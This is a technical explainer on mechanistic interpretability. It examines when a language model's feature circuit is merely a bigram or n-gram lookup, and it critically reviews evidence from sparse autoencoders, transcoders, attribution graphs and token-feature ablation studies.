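# When a feature circuit in a language model is only a bigram or n-gram lookup, and how to test it

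## What it means for a feature circuit to be a lookup

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain these predictions through the computations inside the network. Researchers often propose a feature circuit, which is a graph of features and weighted connections between them, as the explanation of a prediction. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, ideally one that matches something a person can name, such as "ends in the digit 6" or "plural subject".

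Some feature circuits may only look up which token usually comes next. In English text "Obama" often follows "Barack", so a model can predict it from a stored association between the two words without using the rest of the sentence. A diagram of that prediction might show a "Barack" feature, a feature that promotes "Obama", and a strong arrow between them. A computation that uses the whole paragraph could produce much the same diagram once a researcher has removed the weaker connections. The difference matters because researchers cite feature circuits as evidence that models plan ahead or do arithmetic.

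### From token to prediction

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (the attention pattern) and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current one. An MLP layer works on each position separately and can respond to combinations of what that position's vector contains. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

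Only attention can bring information about earlier tokens to the last position. Without attention, everything the model computes there depends only on the last token and any information about its place in the text.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start from the smallest case, a transformer with no layers at all. Such a model embeds a token and unembeds it at once. Let x be a column of numbers with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. Then

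logits = W_U W_E x

and the product W_U W_E is a square table with a column for each current token and a row for each candidate next token. Multiplying by x picks out one column. Two texts that end in the same token get the same prediction, whatever came before.

How good can that prediction be? The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take all the places in a corpus where the current token is a. The model has to use a single distribution q for every one of them, and its average loss there is

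−Σ P(b | a) log q(b), summed over all next tokens b,

where P(b | a) is the share of occurrences of a that b follows. This sum is smallest when q(b) equals P(b | a) for every b. So the ideal column for a holds log P(b | a), plus any constant, since softmax cancels a constant added to a whole column. If "Obama" followed "Barack" 90 per cent of the time and "Hussein" 5 per cent (invented figures), the two logits should differ by log 18, or about 2.9. These next-token frequencies are the bigram statistics of the corpus, and a transformer without layers can learn nothing better.

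A model with only an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix will usually learn bigram probabilities imperfectly. Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a full bigram table would have 2.5 billion entries. With a residual stream 768 numbers wide, as in GPT-2 small, the two matrices would have about 77 million entries between them, so their product can only approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities.

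Larger transformers contain the same product. A token's embedding stays in the residual stream while the layers add to it, so the final vector still includes the original embedding, and W_U acts on that part as it would in a model with no layers. This route, which bypasses every attention and MLP layer, is the direct path. It no longer holds the whole bigram table, because other parts of the model predict some of the same regularities. Elhage and colleagues describe what remains as a kind of residual, often made up of pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

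An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from the n−1 tokens before it. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) computes such predictions by finding every place in the training data where a chosen context occurs and taking the share of those places where a given token comes next. His rules can also skip a token or leave it open. After "the tired dog", one rule uses all three words, another uses only "the" and "dog", and a third pools every phrase that has "the", then any word, then "dog". Each rule uses only tokens within a fixed window, so for a large enough n it is an n-gram lookup, which means its prediction depends only on the last n−1 tokens and could be read from a stored table.

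A trigram lookup needs attention, unlike a bigram lookup, because only attention can combine tokens at different positions. For example, a hyphen alone barely helps predict the next token, but "COVID" followed by a hyphen makes "19" close to certain. An attention head in a circuit therefore doesn't prove that the circuit does contextual computation, if that term means computation whose result changes with earlier tokens while the last few stay the same.

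### Features, dictionaries and attribution graphs

Neurons would be the obvious nodes for a circuit, but many of them respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large stock. It approximates an activation vector x as

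x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where each d_i is a feature's direction, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the f_i from x and sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty keeps most features silent on any one token. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained versions with between 512 and 131,072 features. The whole set of features that such a network learns is its dictionary.

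A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reproduces its own input. Earlier work had suggested the idea without exploring it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) took it up in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because SAE features on either side of an MLP layer are still connected through the layer's neurons, which are hard to disentangle. With transcoders, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is a product of two factors. One is the earlier feature's activation, which varies with the prompt. The other is the same on every prompt and measures how well the vector that the earlier feature adds to the residual stream matches the vector that the later feature responds to. If a model stores something like a table from tokens to next tokens, the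 fixed factors are the place to look for it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can add to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones.

Many features in these dictionaries follow the current token. Bricken and colleagues found a large number that each fired on a single token, apparently on every instance of it, and listed them among features that seemed like bugs. They wondered why the model would use MLP capacity on these features when it could get the same effect by learning different bigram statistics. In the case of the token " P", they concluded that a small dictionary had merged many context-specific features into one that seemed to ignore context. If so, the apparent lookup was an artifact of the small dictionary.

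A token feature is one whose activation the current token mostly explains. The strictest kind, the single-token feature, responds to one vocabulary item and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this kind in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which came from which. Of the 41 transcoder features they could interpret, 6 appeared to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features. The samples are small, but the gap suggests that the choice of dictionary affects how much of a model looks like token matching.

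The terms "unigram" and "bigram" are easy to confuse here. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, call a feature that responds to one token a unigram feature because they count only input tokens. A prediction made from that one token is a bigram prediction because the count also includes the output token.

To turn features into a circuit, most recent work follows Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. Their method produces an attribution graph, which is a feature circuit for a single prompt. It runs the model on the prompt and rewrites the computation, with transcoder features in place of each MLP layer and an error term for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. It then holds the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. What is left is simple enough to add up exactly: the input to any feature is a sum of contributions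 from the token embeddings, the active features in earlier layers and the error terms. Each contribution becomes an edge, with weight

(activation of the source) × (fixed weight from source to target on this prompt).

The logits of the most likely next tokens are at the top of the graph. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) include up to ten of them, stopping earlier if they cover 95 per cent of the probability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the algorithm to Qwen-3 models, formally describes the graph as a weighted acyclic digraph, in which every edge has a direction and a weight and no path returns to its start. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the most influential part. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose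 a fifth of the behaviour explained.

In one of their examples, the circuit uses tokens before the last one. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Separate paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for the word and then features that promote its first letter, and the paths meet in features that promote "DAG". In the graph of a pure bigram lookup, all the weight would be in a single column above the last token, from its embedding through features at that position to the logit.

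A lookup would produce a graph with all its weight in that column, but such a graph doesn't prove that the circuit is a lookup. An attribution graph shows which information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it, so it can miss part of the influence of context. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the rewritten model may use different mechanisms from the original even though its outputs on the prompt match exactly.

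### Three things the word "lookup" can claim

Calling a circuit "only a lookup" can be a claim about its inputs, its outputs, or how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

The input claim is that the circuit's output depends only on the last few tokens. The statistical claim is that the output matches the corpus's n-gram frequencies, regardless of how the circuit computes it. The mechanism claim is that the circuit makes its prediction through the direct path or through a stored per-token table, in which each token activates a fixed set of next-token scores. A token feature can serve as an entry in such a table if it responds to one embedding and adds a vector that raises the logits of particular continuations.

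Published work also uses "lookup" more loosely. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found what they call lookup table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of them responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it contributes to an answer ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. But the last token is "=" in every such sum, so the feature depends on digits that attention has moved from earlier tokens. The input claim for a bigram lookup is therefore false here, and the circuit performs contextual computation by any definition that counts only the final token as local.

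It would be convenient if evidence for one claim carried over to the others. It mostly doesn't.

In a large model, the direct path's contribution depends on the last token alone, and this path is the route described in the mechanism claim. Its contribution still does not match the bigram counts, because it supplies only what the other layers do not. A researcher who compared the column of W_U W_E for a common word with corpus frequencies could therefore find a poor match and wrongly conclude that the path was not a lookup.

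Whole models can also satisfy the input claim without reproducing the bigram statistics of their data. *Attention with Markov* concerns transformers trained on first-order Markov chains, artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A bigram table is all there is to learn, and a single-layer transformer has the capacity to learn it. But these models often get stuck at the unigram distribution, predicting each symbol at its overall frequency regardless of the current symbol. A model in that state satisfies the input claim trivially, because no token affects its output.

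In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the parameters responsible for bigram predictions in trained language models of up to a billion parameters. They froze each model and learned a mask that set most of the weights in its layers to zero, so that the remaining weights would reproduce bigram predictions as closely as possible. They then correlated the masked model's surprisals with those of a true bigram model, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. For every model, they found a subnetwork with a correlation above 0.95. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to reach 0.959.

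The subnetworks have their largest share of parameters in the first MLP layer, and they spread out over the layers as training goes on. Bigram predictions would need none of these parameters if they always ran through the direct path. By the end of training, 17.9 per cent of the subnetwork's parameters in Pythia 1B are in attention layers, although a bigram prediction depends only on the current token. Chang and Bergen also cite earlier work that found neurons in all layers that respond to particular tokens and promote the tokens that usually follow them. So an output can follow the bigram statistics closely even when the computation behind it is spread through the network and not held in a single table.

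In models where W_U is the transpose of W_E, the product W_U W_E is symmetric, so the direct path must raise the logit of "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as that of "Obama" after "Barack". Any asymmetry has to come from the layers.

The masking experiment may not describe the intact model, because a search for a bigram predictor among a billion weights might assemble one that the model never uses. Chang and Bergen found that their method works to some extent even on randomly initialised models, particularly when they supplied trained embeddings. The correlations were lower at random initialisation, though, and removing the subnetworks from trained models badly damaged performance. This is decent evidence that the subnetworks' parameters matter to the model, but it doesn't show whether any particular prediction of "Obama" goes through them.

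The statistical claim can also hold on every prompt tested when the circuit uses context. Hanna and colleagues illustrate their software with a circuit for the prompt "The keys on the cabinet". The circuit contains a feature that appears to fire at the ends of plural subjects. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit of this kind only on openings such as "The keys", "The dogs" and "The doors". The corpus probably favours "are" over "is" after each plural noun, and a circuit that tracks the subject of the sentence favours it too. The circuit would agree perfectly with a bigram table, but this wouldn't show whether it uses context, because the last token is always the subject. In "The keys on the cabinet", the last token is "cabinet", so a bigram table should lean towards "is", while the plural subject still requires "are". A prompt on which the n-gram baseline (a predictor that uses only the last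 n−1 tokens) and the proposed contextual computation disagree is a conflict prompt. Without conflict prompts, a comparison with corpus counts can't tell the two apart.

The last combination is a stored table without local input. In the one-layer transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, each attention head contains a table, as fixed as W_U W_E, that maps the token it attends to onto next-token logits. The row used depends on where the head attends, which may be far back in the text. Rules that combine an earlier token with the current one in this way are called skip-trigrams. Here the mechanism claim is true in its "stored table" form, but the input claim is false.

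The mechanism claim and the input claim aren't completely independent. If a circuit's whole output runs through the direct path, that output depends only on the last token, because the direct path carries nothing else. So the narrow form of the mechanism claim implies the input claim for a bigram. Researchers can seldom use this implication on a feature circuit, since a circuit built from transcoder features includes MLP layers.

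Nguyen draws a related distinction when he calls his n-gram rules a descriptive approximation of the model, meaning that he finds a rule that fits a given prediction after the fact. With an explanatory approximation, he could predict which rule will fit and explain why. Comparing a model with corpus counts mostly yields description in this sense, which supports the statistical claim.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

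The input claim, that the circuit uses only the last few tokens, is the easiest to test by experiment. One test keeps those tokens fixed, changes the earlier ones, and checks whether the circuit's features and output change. A less invasive test compares a feature's activation in the full text with its activation when the model is given only the last few tokens. A third, token-conditional mean ablation, replaces a feature's activation with its average over other occurrences of the same current token, which removes only the part that depends on context. If the prediction stays the same, the circuit wasn't using that part.

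An n-gram baseline tests the statistical claim on the prompts the researcher includes. If those include conflict prompts, the baseline also provides evidence about the input claim. Testing the mechanism claim requires examining the weights to show that a fixed connection from token to logit exists and that it accounts for the prediction.

Looking for token features in a circuit comes before these checks but can't replace them. A token feature at the last position may still vary in strength with the context. A token feature at an earlier position can reach the output only through attention, so the circuit may be using the distant information that a lookup ignores. A token feature may also be simple because of the size of the dictionary, as the " P" features show. This last possibility needs a separate check of whether the conclusion holds with a different dictionary.

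The results of these tests can be a matter of degree. Chang and Bergen also correlated the surprisals of the unmasked models with those of a bigram model, and the correlations ranged from 0.58 for GPT-2 medium and large to 0.74 for Pythia 70M. Real models' predictions are therefore strongly related to bigram predictions but still differ from them substantially. The difference is generally greater for the larger models in each family. An individual circuit can also be partly a lookup, with the last token supplying most of a logit and the context adding the margin that decides between two candidates.

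Nguyen's results make a model look more like a lookup, but they need some discounting as evidence. The top prediction from his n-gram rules matched the transformer's in 79 per cent of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and in 68 per cent on Wikipedia. But for each context he picks the rule that comes closest to the model's actual prediction, and his largest set, with seven tokens of context, contains 378 distinct rules. A fixed n-gram table can't use the model's prediction to choose its rule. The choice of rule may also depend on context in ways that the rules don't capture, and Nguyen acknowledges that how the rule is selected can remain hidden.

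Features also vary in how much they depend on particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) scores a feature by the fraction of its total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Between 30 and 78 per cent of the top-ranked features it examined scored above 0.5, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature that scores 0.55 depends heavily on particular tokens, but 45 per cent of its activation falls on other tokens.

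When a study sets a sharp criterion for which features qualify, the count depends heavily on that criterion. Cho and colleagues require that a feature's strongest activation be well above the second strongest and that one word dominate its top 20 activating tokens. In GPT-2 small, 7,171 features qualified at their loosest setting and 364 at the setting they adopted. They report these as 29.2 and 1.48 per cent, but the percentages divide a count over all twelve layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer, so the raw counts are safer to compare. Most of the drop comes from requiring the token to be a complete word, which cuts the number from 4,227 to 364 when the other two thresholds are already at their adopted values. The start of a word often determines the rest, so the excluded fragments include the tokens whose successors are easiest to predict, which makes the requirement awkward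 for studying lookups.

The value of n is also a choice, and the input claim has no definite meaning without it. A five-token window holds all of "The keys on the cabinet" (if each word is one token), so a large enough table could store "are" as the right continuation. If the window is as long as the prompt, any circuit counts as a lookup, because every prediction a transformer makes depends only on the tokens in the window. The claim therefore has content only when n is small and fixed before the test, and when the prompts put the relevant word outside the window.

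## Finding which features in a circuit are token features

Researchers who suspect that a circuit is a lookup usually start with its features, because the evidence is easy to find. Neuronpedia, a public database of dictionaries, lists the tokens on which each feature was most active. If a feature's list contains "parks", "Park" and "parking", the feature looks like a detector for one word, and a circuit made of such features looks like a table of words.

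A list of this kind shows how narrow a feature is, meaning how few tokens activate it. Narrowness doesn't determine whether earlier tokens also affect the activation, which matters more for a lookup. A feature for plural nouns might fire on thousands of different tokens regardless of what comes before them, and it would then fit in a bigram lookup. A feature that fires only on "bank", and only in texts about rivers, is much narrower but wouldn't fit, because its activation depends on earlier tokens.

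### Three scores for one feature

Cho and colleagues compute two scores from a feature's 20 top activating tokens. The gap ratio compares the highest activation on the list, v1, with the next highest, v2:

gap ratio = (v1 − v2) / v1

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 slots that the most frequent word occupies. It ignores capitalization and the leading space that many tokens include, and in practice it also counts inflected forms with the same stem as one word.

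Token concentration is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. It includes the whole range of activations, weak and strong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* defines the top 30 as the tokens with the highest average activation across all their occurrences in a corpus.

Cho and colleagues list "Parks", in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, as a single-token feature with a gap ratio of 0.38 and a purity of 0.64. Its top activations include "parks", "Park", "parking" and "Recreation". Suppose its highest activation is 10.0 and the next is 6.2 (these and the following figures are invented). The gap ratio is then 3.8 / 10.0 = 0.38. If 13 of its top 20 activations are on forms of "park", the purity is 13 / 20 = 0.65. No whole number out of 20 gives 0.64, so the published score must come from a slightly different calculation. Now suppose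 the feature's activations over a whole corpus add up to 5,000, and its top 30 tokens account for 3,500 of that. Its token concentration is then 0.70, and the other 30 per cent is spread over tokens that may never appear on a list of its strongest examples.

This feature passes the thresholds that Cho and colleagues adopted, a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6, but would fail their stricter setting of 0.4 and 0.7. It would still fit poorly in a bigram table, which needs separate rows for "Parking", often followed by "lot", and "Parks", often followed by "and". A feature that merges the two forms can support a lookup only if its strength, or some other feature, distinguishes them.

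The definition of the gap ratio doesn't specify whether the 20 slots hold distinct vocabulary items or separate occurrences in text. If they hold separate occurrences, the two highest activations could belong to the same word. A feature that responded equally strongly to every "Parks" would then have a gap ratio of zero, and the test would reject it even though it is the feature that best fits a lookup.

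Token concentration can be misleadingly high or low. Thirty tokens is a lot, so a feature that fires equally on "wait", "but", "so" and 27 other words would score 1.0. The 30 tokens are also chosen by highest average activation, so a rare token with one strong activation can displace a common token that accounts for much more of the total activation.

### How many features qualify

Cho and colleagues applied their scores to 3.9 million features from dictionaries for six models: GPT-2 small, three Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They group the dictionaries into three families by training method. The first family combines the GemmaScope dictionaries for the Gemma models with an older set for GPT-2. The second, LlamaScope, covers the Llama and DeepSeek models. The third, BatchTopK, consists of community-trained dictionaries for two of the Gemma models.

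In GPT-2 small, tightening the thresholds cuts the count about twentyfold, from 7,171 features to 364. The published percentages, 29.2 and 1.48, are twelve times too high because the counts were divided by the number of features in a single layer. Out of all 294,912 features, the shares are 2.4 and 0.12 per cent. Across all the settings that Cho and colleagues tried, the count runs from 12,847 down to 148, an 87-fold difference on the same dictionaries. They call their choice conservative, but the chance model they compare it with doesn't show that a gap ratio of 0.3 is unusual, because 99 per cent of the ratios in that model fall anywhere below 0.77.

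Of the 364 features, 331 are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that layer 0 encodes token identity before attention can move information between positions. If so, none of the 24,576 features in that layer can depend on earlier tokens. The criterion picks out 1.35 per cent of them, but the rest would be just as context-free as the "Parks" feature, though less narrow.

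In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the counts look evenly spread, with 82 single-token features in layer 0 and between 99 and 157 in each of the next eleven layers. Much of this difference comes from a change of method. For Gemma, Cho and colleagues did not use activations to detect token features. They used each feature's decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. They measured the cosine similarity between that vector and every token embedding, then computed a gap ratio from the two highest similarities. A feature qualified if its gap ratio was in the top 1 per cent for its layer and its highest similarity exceeded 0.2.

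The detector can never select more than about 1 per cent of a layer's features, which is 164 in a dictionary of 16,384. Six kinds of dictionary of that size, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, gave between 150 and 162 single-token features. Cho and colleagues conclude that the number of such features hardly depends on the activation function, the rule that decides which features stay active. But the limit alone would produce nearly the same agreement between dictionaries.

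The most striking difference between families is also unreliable. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a workshop predecessor that covered 3.5 million features in five models, reported that single-token features were about 46 times as common in layer 0 under GemmaScope as under LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues give the same ratio for Gemma-2-9B against Llama-3.1-8B, but for all layers together. Their rounded percentages are consistent with 23 of 16,384 features in the Gemma model and 1 of 32,768 in the Llama model, which would make the ratio exactly 46. They also acknowledge that the activation-based scores find almost nothing in LlamaScope because a conversion step after training changed how its activations are distributed.

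The decoder-based detector flags 3,759 of 688,128 features for Gemma-2-9B and 2,872 of 1,048,576 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the share for Gemma is about twice the share for Llama. That ratio isn't reliable either, because the 1 per cent ceiling probably hides some of the real difference. A statement such as "8 of the 40 features in this circuit are single-token features" therefore means little without details of the detector, the thresholds and the dictionary.

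### What deleting a token feature shows

A feature can have a clear label and make no difference to the model. To check for this, Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features one at a time. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model and measured

Δ = (logit of token t after deletion) − (logit of token t before),

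where t is the token that they had assigned to the feature. They averaged Δ over all positions where the feature was active, and compared it with the result of deleting random features of similar strength. The logit fell significantly more for the single-token features in 178 of 208 layers, over seven combinations of model and dictionary.

| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant drop | Median Δ | Recovery |
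|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

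Most of the median effects are tiny. A logit change of −0.0024, for example, lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of a percent. The means are larger in magnitude than the medians, particularly in late layers. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the mean Δ goes from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last quarter.

In this experiment, t is meant to be the feature's own token, not the token that usually comes next, so the experiment doesn't test for a bigram table. For example, at the position of "Barack", the model is predicting the next word, which is more likely to be "Obama" than a second "Barack". For a "Barack" feature, Cho and colleagues measure the logit of the second "Barack". If deleting the feature lowers this logit, the feature carries the identity of "Barack" in a form that reaches the output, but the logit of "Obama" could stay the same. A test of the bigram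 entry would delete the same feature at the same positions and measure the logit of "Obama".

The own-token drop also follows partly from how the features were selected. Ignoring normalisation and the effect on later layers, subtracting a feature with activation f and decoder vector d changes the logit of t by −f (w_t · d), where w_t is t's row of the unembedding matrix. Cho and colleagues chose the features because d resembles the embedding of t. In a model that uses the same matrix to embed and unembed, that embedding is w_t, so the selection nearly guarantees a drop. To control for this, they compared the features with others whose decoder vectors were as close as possible to the same embeddings. The single-token features still did significantly more damage in eight of the nine layers tested. However, good matches were scarce, and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B even the poorly matched controls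 lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.

Choosing features by their decoder vectors can also mistake a bigram feature for a token feature. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues count a GemmaScope feature as a single-token feature for "al", but Neuronpedia's automatic description of it is "the word et". If that description is right, the feature fires on "et" and writes "al", as in "et al.", so it is a bigram entry and not a detector of "al". The decoder vector describes what a feature writes, which in late layers may well be the next token. For LlamaScope, Cho and colleagues confirmed that every selected feature fired on its assigned token at least once in 4,096 sequences, but a feature for "et" could easily pass such a weak test. Some of the late-layer results may therefore include features that predict their assigned token rather than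 detect it, and the published totals don't separate these cases.

The families differ most in what Cho and colleagues call recovery. To measure it, they apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream right after the deletion (the logit lens) and check whether the token's rank stays within twice its earlier value. Ranks up to five always count as recovery. LlamaScope features pass in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. Most GemmaScope and BatchTopK results are between 62 and 71 per cent, but GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B reaches 91 per cent. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, since the rest of the residual stream still promotes the token. Such features may still be important, since Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest recovery and by far the largest median drop in the final logit.

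The LlamaScope results all come from the Llama and DeepSeek models and the others from Gemma, although the abstract presents this as a contrast on the same base model. The better evidence is a comparison within the Gemma models, on 627 pairs of features, one from GemmaScope and one from BatchTopK, that are assigned to the same token in the same layer. Deleting the BatchTopK feature generally had larger effects on later layers, while the recovery rates were almost equal. For "al" in layer 22, Δ was −0.38 with one dictionary and −2.72 with the other. So an edge from a token feature to an output may look minor or decisive depending on which dictionary the researcher used to draw the circuit.

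### Putting the token somewhere else

Moving a token into unrelated text tests whether a feature depends on context more directly than narrowness scores do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this test to features that might seem to represent reasoning. Earlier work found such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. Step-by-step solutions contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects one of these words would pass the comparison.

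The study used two collections of written-out reasoning and a sample of general web text, all cut into pieces of 64 tokens. For each model, layer and collection, it ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. It then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into the web text. It tried putting three of these tokens at the start, at random places or in place of other words. It also tried inserting two bigrams, one trigram, or the tokens together with words that often precede them. The study classified each feature using the version with the strongest effect. It called a feature token-driven if its activation rose by d ≥ 0.8, partially token-driven if d was at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven if d was at least 0.2.

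In the main experiments, on two Gemma-3 models and a DeepSeek-R1 model, between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. In the two Gemma-2 models, the share was as low as 43 per cent. Between 23 and 66 per cent met the strictest standard in the main experiments, but only 1 or 2 per cent did in Gemma-2-2B. Taking the best of several versions raises all these figures. Some versions also insert whole phrases, so a feature's response to them doesn't show that a single token was enough.

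A feature can also have a large d while responding far below its usual strength. Suppose a feature's activation on web text has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and inserting the token raises both to 0.3. Then d is about 1.3, well within the token-driven range. But if the feature reaches 10 in its natural contexts, the inserted token has produced only 3 per cent of that, and the context supplies the rest. Tests that use token injection to find lookups should therefore compare the activation after insertion with the activation in the original text.

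Features that didn't respond to insertion went through a second test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected, wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate it, and paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning examples to try to stop it activating. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many fired on openings such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given". A lookup table with a window of five or six tokens could recognise these phrases, though a bigram table couldn't. So the features the study calls "context-dependent" include some that depend only on a short run of words.

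The range of 30 to 78 per cent for features with a token concentration above 0.5 isn't an estimate for whole dictionaries, because it covers only these same candidates, which the study chose because they separate reasoning from other text. Token concentration and the injection results also disagree in places. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, on the mathematics collection, only 32 per cent of the candidates had high concentration, yet 90 per cent responded to insertion. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, on the general collection, 73 per cent had high concentration and 56 per cent responded. The two measures can differ because a feature that fires on 200 different words can have low concentration and still respond to any one of them, while a feature with most of its activation on a few words can still fire only in the right context.

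### Why the strongest examples mislead

A list of top activations shows a feature only at its strongest, but a circuit may use it at moderate strength. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how well examples that activate a feature can be told apart from other examples. Individual MLP neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when it sampled from the full range. A neuron whose strongest activations all fit one pattern can respond to several unrelated things at lower strengths.

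Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment with bigrams shows an even larger gap between two ways of checking a label. They took 1,500 two-token phrases from web text and used sparse probing to find the units whose activity best separates texts that contain a phrase from texts that don't. They scored each separation by AUC, the probability that a random text with the phrase gets a higher activation than a random text without it. The transcoder features scored higher, but the neurons still reached a mean AUC of 0.988. They then looked at the text that activated each selected unit most strongly. It contained the right phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons.

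Both results can be true because any particular phrase is rare. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 10,000 places. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, the neuron activates more strongly on the phrase than on 98.8 per cent of the other places. The neuron helps to detect the phrase, but about 120 other places still activate it more strongly. A researcher who labels a node "the feature for this phrase" because of a high probing score may therefore have found a unit that responds mainly to something else.

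The opposite mistake is also possible, because in about a quarter of cases the example that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature didn't contain the phrase. The feature may still fire on the phrase more weakly. When a feature does detect a two-token phrase, a prediction from it is a trigram prediction, not a bigram one. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these phrase features, rather than the transcoder creating them. Controls with randomly initialised models are relevant to this question.

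Many features also look superficial under stricter semantic tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, show a feature that fires on "wait" whether or not the text abandons a plan. They also sampled 1,000 features at random from a BatchTopK dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B. A feature passed if at least six of ten contexts where it fired strongly shared a concept or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, could explain. Only 17.2 per cent passed. The other 82.8 per cent aren't all token features, because features with no recognisable meaning fail too. Even so, a researcher who finds a "wait" feature in a circuit has little reason to relabel it "reconsidering".

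### Token features in a contextual circuit

A circuit made only of token features can depend on context, even if every label is correct. The likely next word is "mind" after "Please keep that in" and perhaps "writing" after "Please put that in". A circuit for "mind" might contain a "keep" feature at an earlier position, an "in" feature at the last position, and an output, with an attention head carrying information from "keep" to the last position. Both features could have a purity of 1.0 and fire with the same strength wherever their words appear. But both prompts end in "that in", so no bigram or trigram lookup can produce the difference. A 4-gram table could, because it uses the last three tokens, which include "keep" or "put". The position of each token feature therefore matters as much as its label, and a circuit diagram that groups features by meaning can hide their positions.

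Context can also affect the prediction by changing how strongly a feature activates at the last position. Suppose a "Parks" feature has an activation of 10 in an article about city government and 6 in a text about Rosa Parks, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "and". The feature then adds 5 to the logit in the article and 3 in the Rosa Parks text. If nothing else changes, that difference of 2 makes the odds of "and" relative to any other token about 7.4 times higher in the article. The feature's top examples would still all be forms of the same word.

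A circuit can also be a lookup without containing token features. It could combine a plural-noun feature, a feature for words that end in "-ing" and a feature for capitalised words, each of which fires on thousands of tokens. If the current token alone sets all three activations, their combined output is a bigram lookup even though each feature has a low narrowness score. The early layers of GPT-2 small probably contain many features of this kind. To find them, a researcher has to measure how much the last token or few tokens determine each activation, as Dooms and Wilhelm did in their census of GPT-2 features, rather than how few words each feature fires on.

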